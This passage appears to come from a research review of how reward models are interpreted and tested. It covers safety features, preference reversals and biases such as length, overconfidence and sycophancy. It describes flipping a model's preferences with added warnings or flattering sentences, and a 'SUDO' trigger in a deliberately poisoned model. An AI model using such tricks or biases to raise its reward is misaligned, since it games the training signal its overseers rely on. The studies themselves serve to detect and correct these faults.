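The constant C is the average total strength of a feature, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature's totals are 60 and 20 and C is 20, then s is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

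People also rated 500 randomly chosen features, and their ratings exactly matched GPT-4o's for over 80% of them. This is encouraging, but they were judging whether a feature is related to safety, not whether its name is right. A feature for giving harmful advice and one for refusing to give it should both get the top rating.

This distinction matters for the feature with the highest score, number 1472. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm, but its score of 0.59 means it is much more active in the better answers. If the description were right, the people who made the safety data would have favoured harmful answers. It seems more likely that the feature responds to harmful topics, including in answers that refuse to help with them. Another feature is titled "harmful or unsafe content", but the explanations below the title, one by GPT-4o and one by a person, both describe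 avoiding harm.

As a group, however, the 32 features clearly contain information about safety. Shi and colleagues used them to pick 5% of the training comparisons, then reversed which answer was preferred in each. A new reward model trained on the altered data scored 75% on a safety test, down from 95%, with no loss on a test of ordinary conversation. Reversing a random 5% lowered the safety score by only one point. The features were also better than GPT-4o-mini for finding the comparisons that mattered for safety.

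An explanation of a single answer needs more than this, because it depends on the names of individual features. To test a name, we could combine the two approaches by removing the property it describes from an answer and checking that both the feature's strength and the reward change as expected from the name. The causal tests of SARM and SAFER changed a feature's weight or strength directly, without changing the text, so they could show that a feature affects the reward, but not what the feature represents.

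### Features that change when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) avoids the problem of names by choosing features based on their behavior. It calls a feature unstable if the feature's strength changes a lot when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning.

Three kinds of edits reversed a reward model's preferences. In the first, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score until the preference flipped. The second added a warning to the better answer and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe. In a model deliberately trained on corrupted data, adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt was enough.

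They then trained a small neural network to detect these reversals from the differences between the two answers' features. For paraphrases and one strong reward model, it was right 94.6% of the time on a dataset about harmlessness. The same kind of network trained on the raw activations was right 50.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. On questions about facts, the two networks were right 85.3% and 68.1% of the time, respectively.

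Reversed preferences were much easier to detect than to correct. Suppressing the most affected features restored the right preference for about 30% of the harmlessness paraphrases. A learned correction to the score did so for only about 21% of the paraphrases, but it restored 81% of the preferences reversed by added sentences. Suppression also lowered a second reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to about 60%, while the learned correction left it almost unchanged.

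The name "unstable" is well supported because the researchers measured the instability it describes. But using it also assumes that people's preferences stay the same when the wording changes. This is reasonable for a careful paraphrase, but less obvious when a correct answer is followed by a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, since many people would consider that answer worse than the original.

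### A large contribution may have little effect

Nadaf's library divides a reward among the parts of the model that computed it. The last step of a reward model multiplies the final activations by fixed weights and adds the results. Those activations are a sum of contributions from each layer, so the reward splits exactly into one contribution per part, plus a constant and the contribution of the original input.

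This explanation doesn't show how the reward would change if a part behaved differently. To find out, Nadaf took a preferred answer, replaced one part's activations with those from the other answer, and measured how much the reward changed. Each of the two reward models had 64 parts. The average correlation between the parts' rankings by contribution and by effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. A correlation near 1 would mean that parts with larger contributions also had larger effects.

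For one pair of answers, the parts that contributed most were in the last three layers, but replacing them had almost no effect. Replacing parts in the first two layers had the largest effects. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so changing an early layer affects the whole model, whereas other parts can often compensate for a change near the end.

The experiment used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact figures could easily change with more data. But the warning applies to sparse autoencoders too. We can multiply a feature's pattern by the final weights to estimate how much it adds to the reward, but this estimate can mislead if several layers lie between the feature and the score. Nadaf proposes this calculation for features but hasn't tried it yet. SARM avoids this problem because its features feed directly into its score, so changing a feature's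 strength changes the reward by exactly that change times the feature's weight.

### Who has tested the explanations?

Almost all of this evidence comes from models testing other models. In *RewardExplainer*, language models wrote, tested and judged the explanations. Jiang and colleagues' main experiments used reward models and automatic measures of the rewrites, and the tests of SARM, unstable features and *reward-lens* used models too. In *SAFER*, people rated features and described some of them, but didn't use the explanations for any task.

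The prediction test in *RewardExplainer* resembles the test in which people choose between two behaviours, except that a language model makes the choice. The language model received the same two answers that the explanation described, so it didn't have to apply the explanation to anything new.

### Biases in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. It found that biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist despite earlier attempts to remove them.

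One test for length bias used school maths problems. It compared a wrong answer to each problem with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordier versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. A reward model that scores only correctness should rate the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both comparisons. An older model did so more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones did so less often, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers and overcorrected. An explanation that was true of an older reward model, such as "it rewards long answers", may therefore be the opposite of the truth for a newer one.

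To test for overconfidence, researchers added an expression of doubt to answers, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" When the correct answer included this phrase, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Every model also preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same wrong answer with it.

Fein and colleagues could correct some biases by changing the activations. They averaged the activations for hedged answers and for direct answers, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations h of each new answer:

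h' = h − (p · h) p

This reduced biases about length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for sycophancy or for preferences for the writing style of particular language models, which seem to involve more than one direction. If so, a single named feature won't explain them well either.

*reward-lens* found that both reward models it tested strongly penalised sycophancy, which seems to contradict reports of a bias towards it. But this result comes from only two pairs of answers, so it's weak evidence against such a bias.

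### When is a preference a bias?

"This reward model prefers short answers" is a statement about the learned reward. Calling the preference a bias is an explanation by difference, so it requires some idea of the intended reward. Fein and colleagues state theirs openly. They don't ask reward models to ignore length in general, only that extra words shouldn't make a correct answer lose to a wrong one. For uncertainty, they give a ranking from best to worst:

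1. a correct answer
2. a correct answer with doubt
3. a wrong answer with doubt
4. a wrong answer

Researchers can differ on what makes a good answer. *RewardExplainer* lists six suspected biases, including a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, which can make an answer seem more credible than it is. Fein and colleagues consider it a fault when a reward model penalises doubt. These views are compatible if a good answer expresses as much doubt as the evidence justifies, but the feature "expresses doubt" isn't good or bad by itself.

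We would also want a reward for clear steps in most maths answers, but it can raise the score of a wrong one. In another example from *RewardExplainer*, the prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The higher-scoring answer worked through the problem step by step and concluded that v = 24, while the lower-scoring one just gave v = 4. Both are wrong, since v is −1. The explainer correctly identified the steps as something the model rewards, and removing them lowered the score by 3.6 points.

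To find biases automatically, *RewardExplainer* uses people's choices as a stand-in for the intended reward. It treats an explanation as a possible bias only if the explanation passes both rewriting tests and comes from a pair where the reward model disagreed with people. The researchers then added the suspected biases to worse answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better ones. On a test of resistance to such tricks, the scores of two models rose from about 70% to 78% and 79%, and a third from 77% to 78%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data produced 60% to 71% of each improvement, so the explanations account for only part of the gains.

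This filter can't find a bias that the reward model shares with the people who compared the answers. If those people liked flattery and the model learned to reward it, the model's scores will match their choices, and the filter will discard the explanation that describes the problem. Someone has to decide that flattery shouldn't count in an answer's favor. A partial definition of a good answer, such as the ranking by Fein and colleagues, is enough to test for one fault at a time.
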